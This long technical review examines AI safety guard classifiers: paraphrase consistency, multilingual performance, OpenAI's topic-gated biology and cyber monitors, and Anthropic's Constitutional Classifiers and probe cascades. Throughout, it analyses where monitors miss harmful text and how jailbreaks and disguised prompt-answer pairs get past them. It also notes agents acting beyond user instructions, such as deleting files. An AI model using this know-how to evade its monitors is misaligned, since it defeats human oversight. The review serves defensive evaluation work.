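Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points (the paper's 2.5% is relative to each guard's starting accuracy). Training towards the mean or median lowered accuracy by roughly 1%. With the mean, scores drifted upwards until some guards no longer rated any answer confidently unsafe.

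Pinneri and Louizos take the gain as a sign that the guards learned more about meaning. But like the repair against refusal phrases, the training may partly make the guards flag more answers, if the target rule tends to lower safety scores. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) found that Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B had their best F1 when they flagged anything with an unsafe probability above roughly 0.1. At the usual threshold of 0.5, these guards let too much through, so a general shift towards "unsafe" might improve their accuracy even if they had learned nothing more about meaning.

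The training improved calibration for some guards and worsened it for others. A guard is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are safe. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual share of safe answers. This error fell by 28–35% for the Llama Guard models and by 8–12% for ShieldGemma. For Granite Guardian, which had the best calibration at the start, it rose by 46% in the larger version and 90% in the smaller one. The largest improvement in the paper's results table is 35%, which is less than the "up to 40%" given in its abstract.

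To test whether the training only taught the guards to ignore one model's habits, Pinneri and Louizos paraphrased answers in four styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic, and pirate talk. The average flip rate fell from 48% to 23% for confidently unsafe answers, from 85% to 70% for ambiguous ones, and from 18% to 16% for confidently safe ones, though it rose in 4 of the 18 combinations of guard and answer group. Some of the gain carried over to the new styles, but they still changed many verdicts.

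### Consistently wrong

After training, ShieldGemma 2B had the lowest average flip rate of the six guards, but its accuracy was 49.1%, slightly worse than chance. A guard that passes everything would have a flip rate of zero. So would a guard that reads only the prompt, because rewording the answer would not change its verdict. The HaloGuard developers found this shortcut in their own model.

Training for consistency alone can produce a model that gives the same answer to every question. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they trained it only to give the same answer to reworded questions, it learned to answer "Yes" every time, and its accuracy dropped to chance. Adding a loss term that rewarded correct answers prevented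 this. The rate at which rewording changed the model's answer then fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%.

A model can be consistent and accurate while ignoring the input it should be using. In *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan removed the X-ray and checked whether the model's answer changed. One model had a flip rate of 1.5% on 732 questions, but for 98.5% of them its answers were both consistent and unchanged without the image. It was right 83% of the time because "yes" was usually the correct answer. The researchers recommend running this check alongside every consistency test. For a guard that judges answers, the equivalent would be to remove the answer, or swap in a harmless one, and see whether the verdict changes.

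Pinneri and Louizos address the problem by choosing a less biased target and checking accuracy afterwards on human labels. This check would catch a guard that had learned to give every answer the same verdict, but the loss doesn't measure whether a verdict is right. A mistake that affects most versions of an answer will usually remain after training or spread to the other versions. Adding labelled examples, as in the X-ray study, would counter this but would require labels again.

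Another limit is that one small model wrote and filtered all the automatic paraphrases, so the guard learns to be consistent only over wordings that this model produces and accepts. Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge that the training and test paraphrases may share the model's style, and they call for tests with human-written variants. They also say that their method targets natural variation, not deliberate attacks. Someone trying to get past a guard can keep searching for a wording that works, and even after training, 34–65% of flagged answers had at least one paraphrase that the guard passed.

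### The same meaning in another language

Translating a text changes nearly every word but should not change the guard's verdict. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guard can do well in English and much worse in other languages, even if it can reason in them, because its training never tested its judgement in those languages.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* compared guards' scores in English with their scores in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese, using translations that native speakers had corrected. The metric was the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds into one score out of 100. For prompts on general topics, the guards scored an average of 5.7 points lower in these languages than in English. Llama Guard 3 8B lost only 3.5 points, while its successor, Llama Guard 4 12B, lost 8.0 and the smallest version of PolyGuard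 lost 15.5. Scores were lowest in Tamil and Burmese.

Prompts that require knowledge of local taboos caused a much larger drop of about 36 points, and the drop was almost the same in English. Translating prompts into English before they reach the guard would therefore not solve that problem. Part of the drop may come from the measure, which tends to be lower when fewer prompts are harmful.

The gap is wider for African languages. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, started from questions by experts in six African countries and had language models write safety policies and conversations that follow or break them. They then translated these into ten languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Zulu. The table gives the F1 of six of the eight guards they tested:

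| Guard | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

PolyGuard is the only guard that did not get worse, but its performance is mediocre. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard loses 19 points and still scores 17 points higher than PolyGuard. Keeping the policy in English raised the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's score by almost 30 points, which is an easy change for operators because they already write the policy.

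Translation errors probably cause some of the measured gap. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate and an automatic quality check, and native speakers reviewed only 20 samples in each of four languages.

Chat models seem to have closed most of this gap. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), 13 models from 2025 and 2026 gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of harmful prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese and to 22.2% in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, a difference small enough to be chance. Switching from English to a less widely used language may now reduce a guard's performance more than that of the chat model it protects.

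Translations could in principle serve as paraphrases in consistency training, but the target would have to be chosen carefully. If a guard flags a harmful answer in English but passes it in nine other languages, a target based on the majority would teach it to pass the English version too. Training on labelled translations avoids this problem. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains a guard on translated data in only 13 of them, on the assumption that the guard will also improve in related languages.

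### Paying once or on every request

Consistency training is done once and takes little computation. Pinneri and Louizos used a single graphics card and trained only a small set of added weights, so the guard needs little or no extra computation after training.

A service could instead leave the model unchanged and compare several paraphrases of each text as it arrives. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues protect chat models this way by combining a model's predictions for several reworded copies of a prompt. This needs no retraining, but it adds computation to every request.

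Most of that extra time goes to writing the paraphrases. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that one check by Llama Guard 3 8B takes 29 milliseconds, so seven checks in a row would take about 0.2 seconds. In a question-answering system described in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), using six paraphrases made each answer 23 to 83 times slower, and generating them took 67–97% of the time. If a guard slowed by the same factor, a 29-millisecond check would take 0.7 to 2.4 seconds. Processing several wordings together saves only some of the computation. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robot control, four wordings in one batch still required three times as much computation as one.

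The benefit is also uncertain. According to the robot study, averaging over wordings replaces the error from one wording with the average error from all of them, which helps only if the errors are smaller or cancel out. In its experiments, they did not cancel. Before training, the six guards flagged a paraphrase of only 0.5–4.3% of the answers they passed, which suggests that blocking an answer whenever any paraphrase is flagged would rarely change the outcome.

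*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi) uses paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt. The audit covers five guards and 150 harmless prompts from benchmarks for excessive refusals. At their default thresholds, the guards flagged 5–92% of the harmless paraphrases. The new thresholds brought false positive rates to 11–23%, but the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. One likely reason is that a harmful prompt doesn't stand out from its own paraphrases if the guard gives them all equally high scores. The consistency that Pinneri and Louizos train for could therefore make harmful prompts harder to detect with this method.

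## OpenAI's topic gate and other rules for when a classifier runs

A guard only helps with text that reaches it, however consistent its verdicts are. OpenAI's biology monitor uses a gate based on topic, and the company has published test results for both the gate and the model behind it.

### From topic to threat

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the monitor for ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs programs for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took precautions as if it could.

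In OpenAI's monitor, a fast topic classifier decides whether a text concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model classifies it under OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats. The taxonomy covers help with weapons, practical laboratory help that could serve either an attack or a vaccine project, and general explanations that would not enable anyone to do the lab work. The monitor should block everything except the general explanations. OpenAI runs the topic classifier on all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer, but runs the reasoning model only on the text that the classifier passes on.

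A topic classifier can recognise biology in a text that contains none of the words on a keyword gate's list. It passes on both dangerous questions and students' homework, so it doesn't have to tell them apart, and a user who hides only a bad intention gains nothing at this stage. The monitor also checks answers, so a disguise has to carry over into the answer, which is harder if someone wants to use that answer in a laboratory.

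The topic is still a trigger, though. The classifier may label a harmful biology text off-topic, perhaps because the subject is clear only from earlier messages or because the text resembles engineering or data analysis. The reasoning model then never evaluates it.

A topic gate can also leave a gap if its chosen topic is too narrow. OpenAI applied its precautions for ChatGPT agent to both biology and chemistry, but it described the gate as checking only for biology. Only the model's refusals and any other safeguards could have blocked a purely chemical request. The 2026 version of the monitor also covers chemistry.

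### Multiplying the published figures

OpenAI tested the topic classifier and the reasoning model separately:

| Classifier | What it had to pick out | Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology among all conversations | Resembled real traffic, synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Weapons content and risky practical help among biology conversations | Difficult cases, labelled by biologists | 83.8% | 64.7% |

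Multiplying the two recalls gives an estimate for the whole cascade:

**0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804**

OpenAI's figures imply that the gate would miss 4 of every 100 harmful texts and the reasoning model would miss about 16 of the other 96, though OpenAI has not reported this result itself.

The real figure could easily be higher or lower. The reasoning model's test set included borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so its recall on ordinary harmful requests is probably above 83.8%. The 96.0% is the gate's recall on biology in general. An undisguised question about growing a virus is more obviously biology than a question about a houseplant, so the gate may catch more than 96% of undisguised harmful requests. It may catch far fewer disguised ones, which would be rare in a sample of ordinary traffic. If some disguise lowered the gate's recall to 50% and left the reasoning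 model's unchanged, the cascade's recall would drop to 42%.

The model also provides protection without the monitor. It responded safely to 87.9% of a set of challenging prompts written by biologists. If the monitor caught 80% of the remaining 12.1%, about 2.4% of the prompts would produce an unsafe answer that reached the user. This assumes the model and the monitor fail independently. OpenAI says it now trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less correlated, but a prompt that hides its purpose well could still get past both.

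Independence matters even more over many requests. OpenAI expects that anyone trying to cause severe biological harm would need to keep asking for weeks or months. If each harmful answer independently had a 20% chance of getting through, the chance of getting five in a row would be 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. But a disguise that works once will often work again, so the fifth answer may be barely harder to get than the first. This is why OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks, where one prompting strategy works on most harmful requests. It also bans users it catches trying.

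The gate's precision determines how much the reasoning model has to read:

**Escalated share = biology's share of traffic × 0.960 ÷ 0.737 = 1.30 × biology's share**

If 2% of conversations concerned biology, the reasoning model would read about 2.6% of them. OpenAI can set the gate's threshold low because a false alarm there only uses some extra compute, whereas a false alarm by the reasoning model blocks a legitimate answer. More than a third of the reasoning model's flags in the test were wrong, although borderline cases made that share higher than it would be on a typical set of harmful and harmless requests. The model's precision on real traffic also depends on how rare harmful requests are, as in the earlier base-rate example. OpenAI accepts that the monitor will sometimes block safe uses. In one exercise, 16 testers with doctorates in relevant fields made 179 submissions, 25 of them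 to report that the model had been too cautious.

### Attacks on the model and attacks on the monitor

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reused the same topic classifier and reasoning model without retesting them. The new evidence came from people trying to break the system.

Participants in a competition run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to get weapons-related biology information out of GPT-5 and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI sorted the reports into six types and reviewed ten examples of each. It concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two were grading errors. This result may overstate the monitor's coverage, because "would have blocked" suggests that participants were mainly working against the model and could not adjust their attacks to the monitor's verdicts.

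The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had much more information, including the monitor's design, the biology policy and the reasoning behind the monitor's verdicts. It found a jailbreak that got past every layer, and OpenAI was patching it at the time of release. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours on the system and found a possible way past the monitor, but it made the answers much worse. In four earlier rounds of testing on ChatGPT agent, the Institute had found seven universal attacks, and OpenAI patched all of them.

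Ordinary users don't have the Institute's access, so these attacks would have taken them longer to find. OpenAI also expects the attempts would have triggered enough flags to get the account banned. But the contrast with Gray Swan's results is a reason not to treat 58 out of 60 as the monitor's recall against someone trying to avoid it. The results also don't show how often an attack got past the topic gate and how often it misled the reasoning model, which would determine what OpenAI needed to fix.

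### Adding chemistry and cyber

OpenAI later extended the monitor to cybersecurity. It first treated a model as highly capable in that area in February 2026 and has strengthened the safeguards with every launch since. For the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI used a common monitor design for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Two of OpenAI's figures for the GPT-5.6 safeguards are hard to interpret. The biological safeguards had an early recall of 93.5% on key prompts from testers attempting tasks related to novel threats. That is higher than the 80% above, but the prompts were different and the 93.5% covers the safeguards as a whole. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than earlier ones, but some of that increase could be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges friction for harmless users and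 lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a wider gate. It combines an updated version of the older topic classifiers with new ones that read the model's activations, and it escalates a text if any of them flags it. Suppose one classifier has a recall of 96% and another 90%. If their errors are independent, 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4% of the relevant texts get past both. If the second misses everything the first misses, recall stays at 96%. Classifiers with different inputs, such as text and activations, seem more likely to make different mistakes. Combining classifiers also adds false alarms, but at this stage these mostly use extra compute.

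Cybersecurity is probably a harder topic for a gate than biology. Few conversations are about biology, but much ordinary programming involves passwords, networks or bugs. A gate that escalated everything related to security might send a large share of all coding traffic to the reasoning model, and a narrower one would have to pick out the requests that look risky. OpenAI describes the system as escalating "higher-risk" cyber content, so its gate may already select partly by how suspicious a request looks, as the gates in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do.

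OpenAI now also evaluates the gate and the reasoning model together, which is better than multiplying their separate recalls from different test sets. The test includes synthetic examples, borderline cases from real traffic and conversations from the company's investigators. If OpenAI's own monitors helped find the real conversations, the test will contain few that the gate misses.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran an external test of the whole system. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol, which is a substantial drawback for a service with many biologists among its users. These figures combine the model's own refusals with the monitor's blocks, so the differences can't be attributed to the gate alone.

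### What the reasoning model costs

The reasoning model in Astra's monitor is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 for other developers to run themselves. The developer supplies a written policy along with the text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a verdict, so developers can change the policy without retraining the model. But the model has to read the policy and write out its reasoning for each text, while an ordinary classifier only computes a score.

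In its announcement, OpenAI warned that classifying content with a reasoning model takes a lot of time and compute. Safety reasoning had accounted for up to 16% of all compute in some of its recent launches. To save compute, the company runs small classifiers before the reasoning model. To avoid delays, it sometimes runs the reasoning model alongside the conversation and intervenes only if the model finds a problem. OpenAI also noted that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

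Safety reasoning uses 16% of the compute, or 16 units for every 84 units of other compute. If the gate passed on twice as much text of similar length, safety reasoning would use roughly 32 units, or about 28% of the new total. This could be worthwhile if it caught many more harmful texts, but the gate already has a recall of 96% on ordinary biology, so most of the extra text would probably be harmless.

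OpenAI does not use a topic gate for misalignment. With Astra, it added a monitor that checks whether an agent is acting outside its user's instructions, for example by deleting files that nobody asked it to delete. This can happen in a conversation about any topic, so a topic gate would make little sense. The monitor covers all external use of Astra with tools, except through one interface that does not let the model reason and use tools at the same time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this comes at "significant compute cost".

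### When to check an answer

A service also has to decide at what point in an answer to run the guard. The timing of the check can work as a trigger too, because harmful text may reach the user before the check runs.

In the table's hypothetical example, the model writes a 600-token answer at 50 tokens a second, in 25-token sentences. The service shows each piece of text only after the guard has checked it, and the table leaves out the time the guard takes.

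| Time of check | Number of checks | Longest wait for text | Tokens read if the guard starts over each time | Tokens read if it keeps its earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of answer | 1 | 12 seconds | 600 | 600 |
| Every 100 tokens | 6 | 2 seconds | 2,100 | 600 |
| Every sentence | 24 | 0.5 seconds | 7,500 | 600 |
| Every token | 600 | 0.02 seconds | 180,300 | 600 |

Checking at the end gives the guard the most information, but few people would accept a 12-second blank screen before every answer. Showing the text immediately and deleting it later avoids the wait, but the user may already have read or copied it. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem with ChatGPT agent, where prohibited biology content could appear briefly in the model's reasoning summary or action record before the monitor blocked the final answer. The company thought such fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough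 to do harm.

Fixed intervals shorten the wait, but they can split a sentence, so the guard may have to judge a clause without the "never" or "for example" that follows. Running the guard at sentence boundaries, as *SentGuard* proposes, avoids this and still keeps the wait to about half a second here. It works less well for code, tables and long lists, which may have no sentences.

The last two columns of the table suggest that checking every token is practical only if the guard reuses its computation from earlier tokens. The guard also has to be fast. *RealGuard* reports that a single check by Llama Guard 3 8B takes about 29 milliseconds. The model in the example produces a new token every 20 milliseconds, so a guard that slow would fall further behind with each token.

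The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, solves this by adding small classification layers on top of a language model. As each token arrives, the guard processes only that token, reusing its results for the earlier text, and labels the answer so far as safe, controversial or unsafe. It also saves time by not writing out a verdict. The guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so an operator can trade some accuracy for speed.

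Finding labels to train it on was harder, because safety datasets usually label whole answers and a streaming guard needs labels that show where an answer becomes unsafe. The Qwen team cut harmful answers off at successive points and had language models write several continuations from each point. If nearly all the continuations were unsafe, the answer had probably become harmful by then. A judge model then checked whether the text up to that point was unsafe on its own.

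That last check is needed because the opening of an answer can predict harm without being harmful itself. A guard trained only on the continuations could learn to stop answers that begin the way harmful ones usually do, which would turn the opening words into a trigger. The labels also depend on the models that wrote the continuations. A model that often refuses halfway through an answer would produce fewer unsafe continuations, which would move the label to a later point.

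More frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless answer, the guard would stop 0.1% of harmless answers with one check at the end, 2.4% with a check after each sentence and 45% with a check at every token. The real increase is much smaller because verdicts on neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated. Even so, a token-by-token guard needs a stricter threshold or smoothing. One option is to require several unsafe verdicts in a row, though the guard would then miss very short harmful answers.

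OpenAI varies when its monitor checks an answer according to the risk. On the version of GPT-5 for outside developers, it may hold back each answer to a user it has already flagged until the monitor clears it. For other users, it may run the monitor while the model is writing and interrupt the answer if the monitor finds a problem. Users OpenAI hasn't flagged, including anyone with a new account, may therefore see some harmful text before OpenAI interrupts the answer.

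In higher-risk uses of Astra, small classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes. If they detect signs of upcoming harmful content, the system stops showing new text while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or resumes it. Most users never notice a delay, and the more compute-intensive check runs only when needed. However, the small classifiers also act as a gate, since they determine when the stream pauses.

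The misalignment monitor runs alongside the agent without delaying its actions. It can pause or end a conversation when it finds a serious problem, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur first. For some requests from outside developers, it can send an alert but can't stop the agent automatically, because nothing in the requests links them into one conversation.

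## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

OpenAI's gate selects texts by topic, and a reasoning model then looks for the harmful ones. Anthropic also runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more, but its first check already looks for signs of harm. The company has published the relative compute used by each version of its classifiers and the results of paid attacks on them, so outsiders can test at least some of its claims.

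### A written list of what to block and what to allow

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the content the classifiers should block and the content they should allow. In Anthropic's example, they should allow a recipe for mustard but block one for mustard gas.

A language model without safety training writes prompts for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers then create more examples by translating and rewording these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also remove accidental refusals, which may help against the refusal shortcut that Feng and colleagues found but doesn't supply the missing counterexamples.

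The published list for chemical weapons uses some of the same phrases in its forbidden and permitted halves. It forbids scaling up production of certain chemicals and developing release systems for a weapon, but permits scaling up production in agriculture and developing release systems for a computer program. A classifier trained on both halves can't rely on the phrase "scaling up production" alone. Sharma and colleagues don't say that this was the purpose, but the effect should be similar to that of the balanced data Liu and colleagues used to reduce reliance on sensitive words.

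The permitted half also includes many plainly harmful things that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, such as making a gun at home or hacking into a power grid. The classifier is supposed to ignore these, so its results apply only to chemical weapons, and other safeguards have to handle the rest.

Anthropic trained two classifiers on this data. One read the prompt, and the other read the answer without the prompt, scored it token by token, and stopped it when the score passed a threshold. The team also checked whether the text users would have seen before the stop was already harmful, which it was in about 1.2% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts.

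### The robust version and the usable version

The 2025 paper's headline figures come from a test with synthetic jailbreaks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of them without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of production traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points.

Both figures are imprecise. The 0.38-point increase in refusals amounts to 19 of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. The 23.7% cost figure is estimated from the company's list prices and assumes that the classifier reads each answer once instead of as it streams. Prompts averaged 19,323 tokens and answers 607, so prompts made up about 97% of the text the two classifiers read.

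The best-known result comes from an earlier prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get it to answer ten forbidden questions with a single strategy. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none of their 113 reports described a strategy that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype used larger classifiers with strict thresholds and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

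Anthropic then put a version focused on chemical weapons online for a week, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours making more than 300,000 attempts to jailbreak it. Four people got through all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker couldn't do, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, the demo is a better guide than the prototype to what a usable version of this design could withstand.

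### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Further attacks succeeded because the classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, and each looked harmless on its own. Disguising a harmful exchange in this way also makes the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another. This loss provides some protection, but the gap between the two figures suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

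Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first, then checks each new batch of tokens in the answer together with everything before it. They used the prompt classifier for this without special training and had it continue reading into the answer, which suggests that the old system had mainly lacked context.

To compare the two systems, Anthropic again paid people to attack them, this time with eight questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the model answered more than five of the eight in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system (18.7 per million) and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier (8.8 per million).

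The reduction by half is uncertain. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the attempts, so if the two systems were equally secure, it would be expected to have three or four of the 15 vulnerabilities, and it would have two or fewer about 25% of the time by chance. The time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is more secure, but this evidence is equally weak. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work, while only one attack on the exchange classifier did, after 100 hours.

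The exchange classifier also used 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to read the answers. This increase is hard to reconcile with the token counts from 2025. If answers were still only 3% of the text, using a larger model to read them would have added a few percent at most. Either answers had become much longer, or checking text in small batches takes far more compute than reading it all at once. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the difference.

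### What the cascade saves

The next version added a smaller exchange classifier as a first stage. As in the earlier cascade example, this stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages use 43.3% of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that total.

Escalating less traffic would save little compute. If the first stage escalated nothing, compute use would still be 0.333. Escalating twice as much would raise it only to 0.533, so there is room to make the first stage more sensitive. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used less compute.

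The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade. If the 2025-style system's compute is set at 100, the exchange classifier used 150 and the cascade used 27.8. The cascade's compute was 0.433 times that of running the new second stage on everything, which would therefore use about 64. So the newer, more efficient classifier reduced compute by a factor of 2.3 (150 ÷ 64), and the cascade reduced it by another factor of 2.3. The paper attributes a factor of 3 to the new classifier alone, which doesn't fit its other figures unless the rounding is generous.

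The attacks that the first stage misses matter more than the compute it uses. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold so that it flagged "the vast majority" of examples from Anthropic's internal attack collections. They don't give the exact share, and those collections contain only attacks that somebody had already thought of.

Attackers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the cascade, the same rate as for the exchange classifier. This result does not suggest that the small first stage made the system much more vulnerable.

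### Borrowing the protected model's own work

Anthropic had already studied first stages that use less computation in 2025. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested several classifiers that reuse computation the protected model performs anyway. They trained these classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for help with biological weapons, and compared them with separate classifiers of different sizes on how well they detected harmful prompts at low false positive rates.

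| Classifier | Assumed cost, as a share of the protected model's | Detection comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, activations averaged over the whole prompt | 0.1% | Worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average of token scores | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe reading the end of an added question about harm | 3% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
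| Protected model with only its last layer retrained | 4.25% | A separate model costing 25% |

The costs of the two cheapest probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the real architecture secret.

The first two probes differ only in how they combine the tokens, but the one that uses a moving average is far better. Averaging over a whole prompt dilutes the effect of a short harmful passage. The moving average gives half the weight to the newest token's score and half to the previous average, and the probe classifies the prompt by the highest value reached. After a run of zeros, one token with a score of 1 raises the average to 0.5, a second raises it to 0.75 and a third to 0.875. A short harmful passage therefore stands out wherever it occurs, while a single odd token has a limited effect.

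The study also used each of these as the first stage of a cascade, with a full-size classifier as the second. The best combinations used less than a tenth of the full-size classifier's compute and detected nearly as much. The best first stage depends on how much compute the cascade can use. If the limit is 5% of the full-size classifier's compute, the retrained layer uses 4.25 percentage points and leaves enough to escalate 0.75% of traffic, while the probe uses 0.1 points and leaves enough to escalate 4.9%.

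Some cascades did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone, because the first stage screened out some of that classifier's false alarms. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the attacks in the test set were written to get past other classifiers, not the probes. The researchers thought that a probe might do worse under direct attack, partly because it is built into the model that the attacker is manipulating.

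### Teaching a probe to wait for the harm

The 2026 system's linear probe reads the activations of all the model's layers and scores each token. The score is the estimated log-odds of harm, so 0 means that harm is as likely as not, and a negative score means that it is less likely. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

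A probe that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens. If one token scores +20 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −0.6 and the probe raises no alarm. A harmful passage has to keep scoring high to trigger one. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In live use, they switch to a moving average that requires storing only one number.

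The other change concerns labels, which apply to a whole exchange. Two exchanges can open with the same harmless sentences, after which one turns harmful and the other doesn't. An ordinary loss counts every position equally, so it pushes the probe to call the shared opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other. The best it can do is to score the opening as a toss-up. The Qwen team dealt with a similar problem by relabelling its data. Cunningham and colleagues left the labels alone and changed the loss:

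**Loss = sum over positions of (weight × error)**

**Weight of a position = e^(its smoothed score) ÷ sum of e^(smoothed score) over all positions**

Positions with high scores get nearly all the weight. The error is the usual one, minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Here is what the weighting does to two invented exchanges with 60 positions each:

| Exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
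|---|---|---|
| Harmful: 50 opening positions score −4, the last 10 score +3 | 3.36 | 0.07 |
| Harmless: 59 positions score −4, one scores +3 | 0.07 | 2.89 |

In the first exchange, the probe correctly gave low scores during the opening and higher scores once the harm began. With equal weights, the low scores in the opening incur a large penalty. Under the new weights, the 50 opening positions together account for less than half a percent of the total weight, so the probe can keep scoring them as harmless with little penalty.

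The second exchange shows the reverse. One confident false alarm barely changes an average over 60 positions, but in use it would cut off a harmless answer, so the new weights penalise it heavily. The probe also can't keep the loss low by giving low scores everywhere. If a harmful exchange scored −4 at all 60 positions, they would all have equal weight and the loss would be about 4.

Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on a fixed test set, and using both worked best. The combination also beat the loss function from the 2025 system. About 1.4% of the test attacks succeeded when the classifier read all the layers, and the share was always higher when it read fewer.

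The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack campaigns. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats, the probe beat the small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the larger second-stage one. But it flagged more harmless science questions, which is a reason not to let it block anything by itself when another classifier can check the exchange.

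### The combined system

In the final version, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two log-odds:

**Final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier**

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −4, the result is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the classifier's evidence that the exchange is harmless outweighs the probe's evidence that it is harmful. On the test exchanges, the combination let fewer attacks through than either part alone. Combining two separate classifiers helped much less, probably because their scores were more closely correlated than those of the probe and the classifier.

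In this design, the probe's score determines whether the classifier runs and, if it does, supplies slightly more than half of the final score. An attack that lowers the probe's score far enough gets past both stages because the classifier never runs, and a smaller reduction still lowers the final score. In the earlier cascade, the first stage only determined whether the second stage ran, and the second stage alone determined the result.

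Anthropic tested the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which classifiers run on real conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. At those rates, 10 million requests would produce 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals, so the combined score clears about 99% of the requests the probe escalates. If 1 request in 100,000 were harmful, as in the earlier base-rate example, only 100 of the 10 million would be harmful, and at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes.

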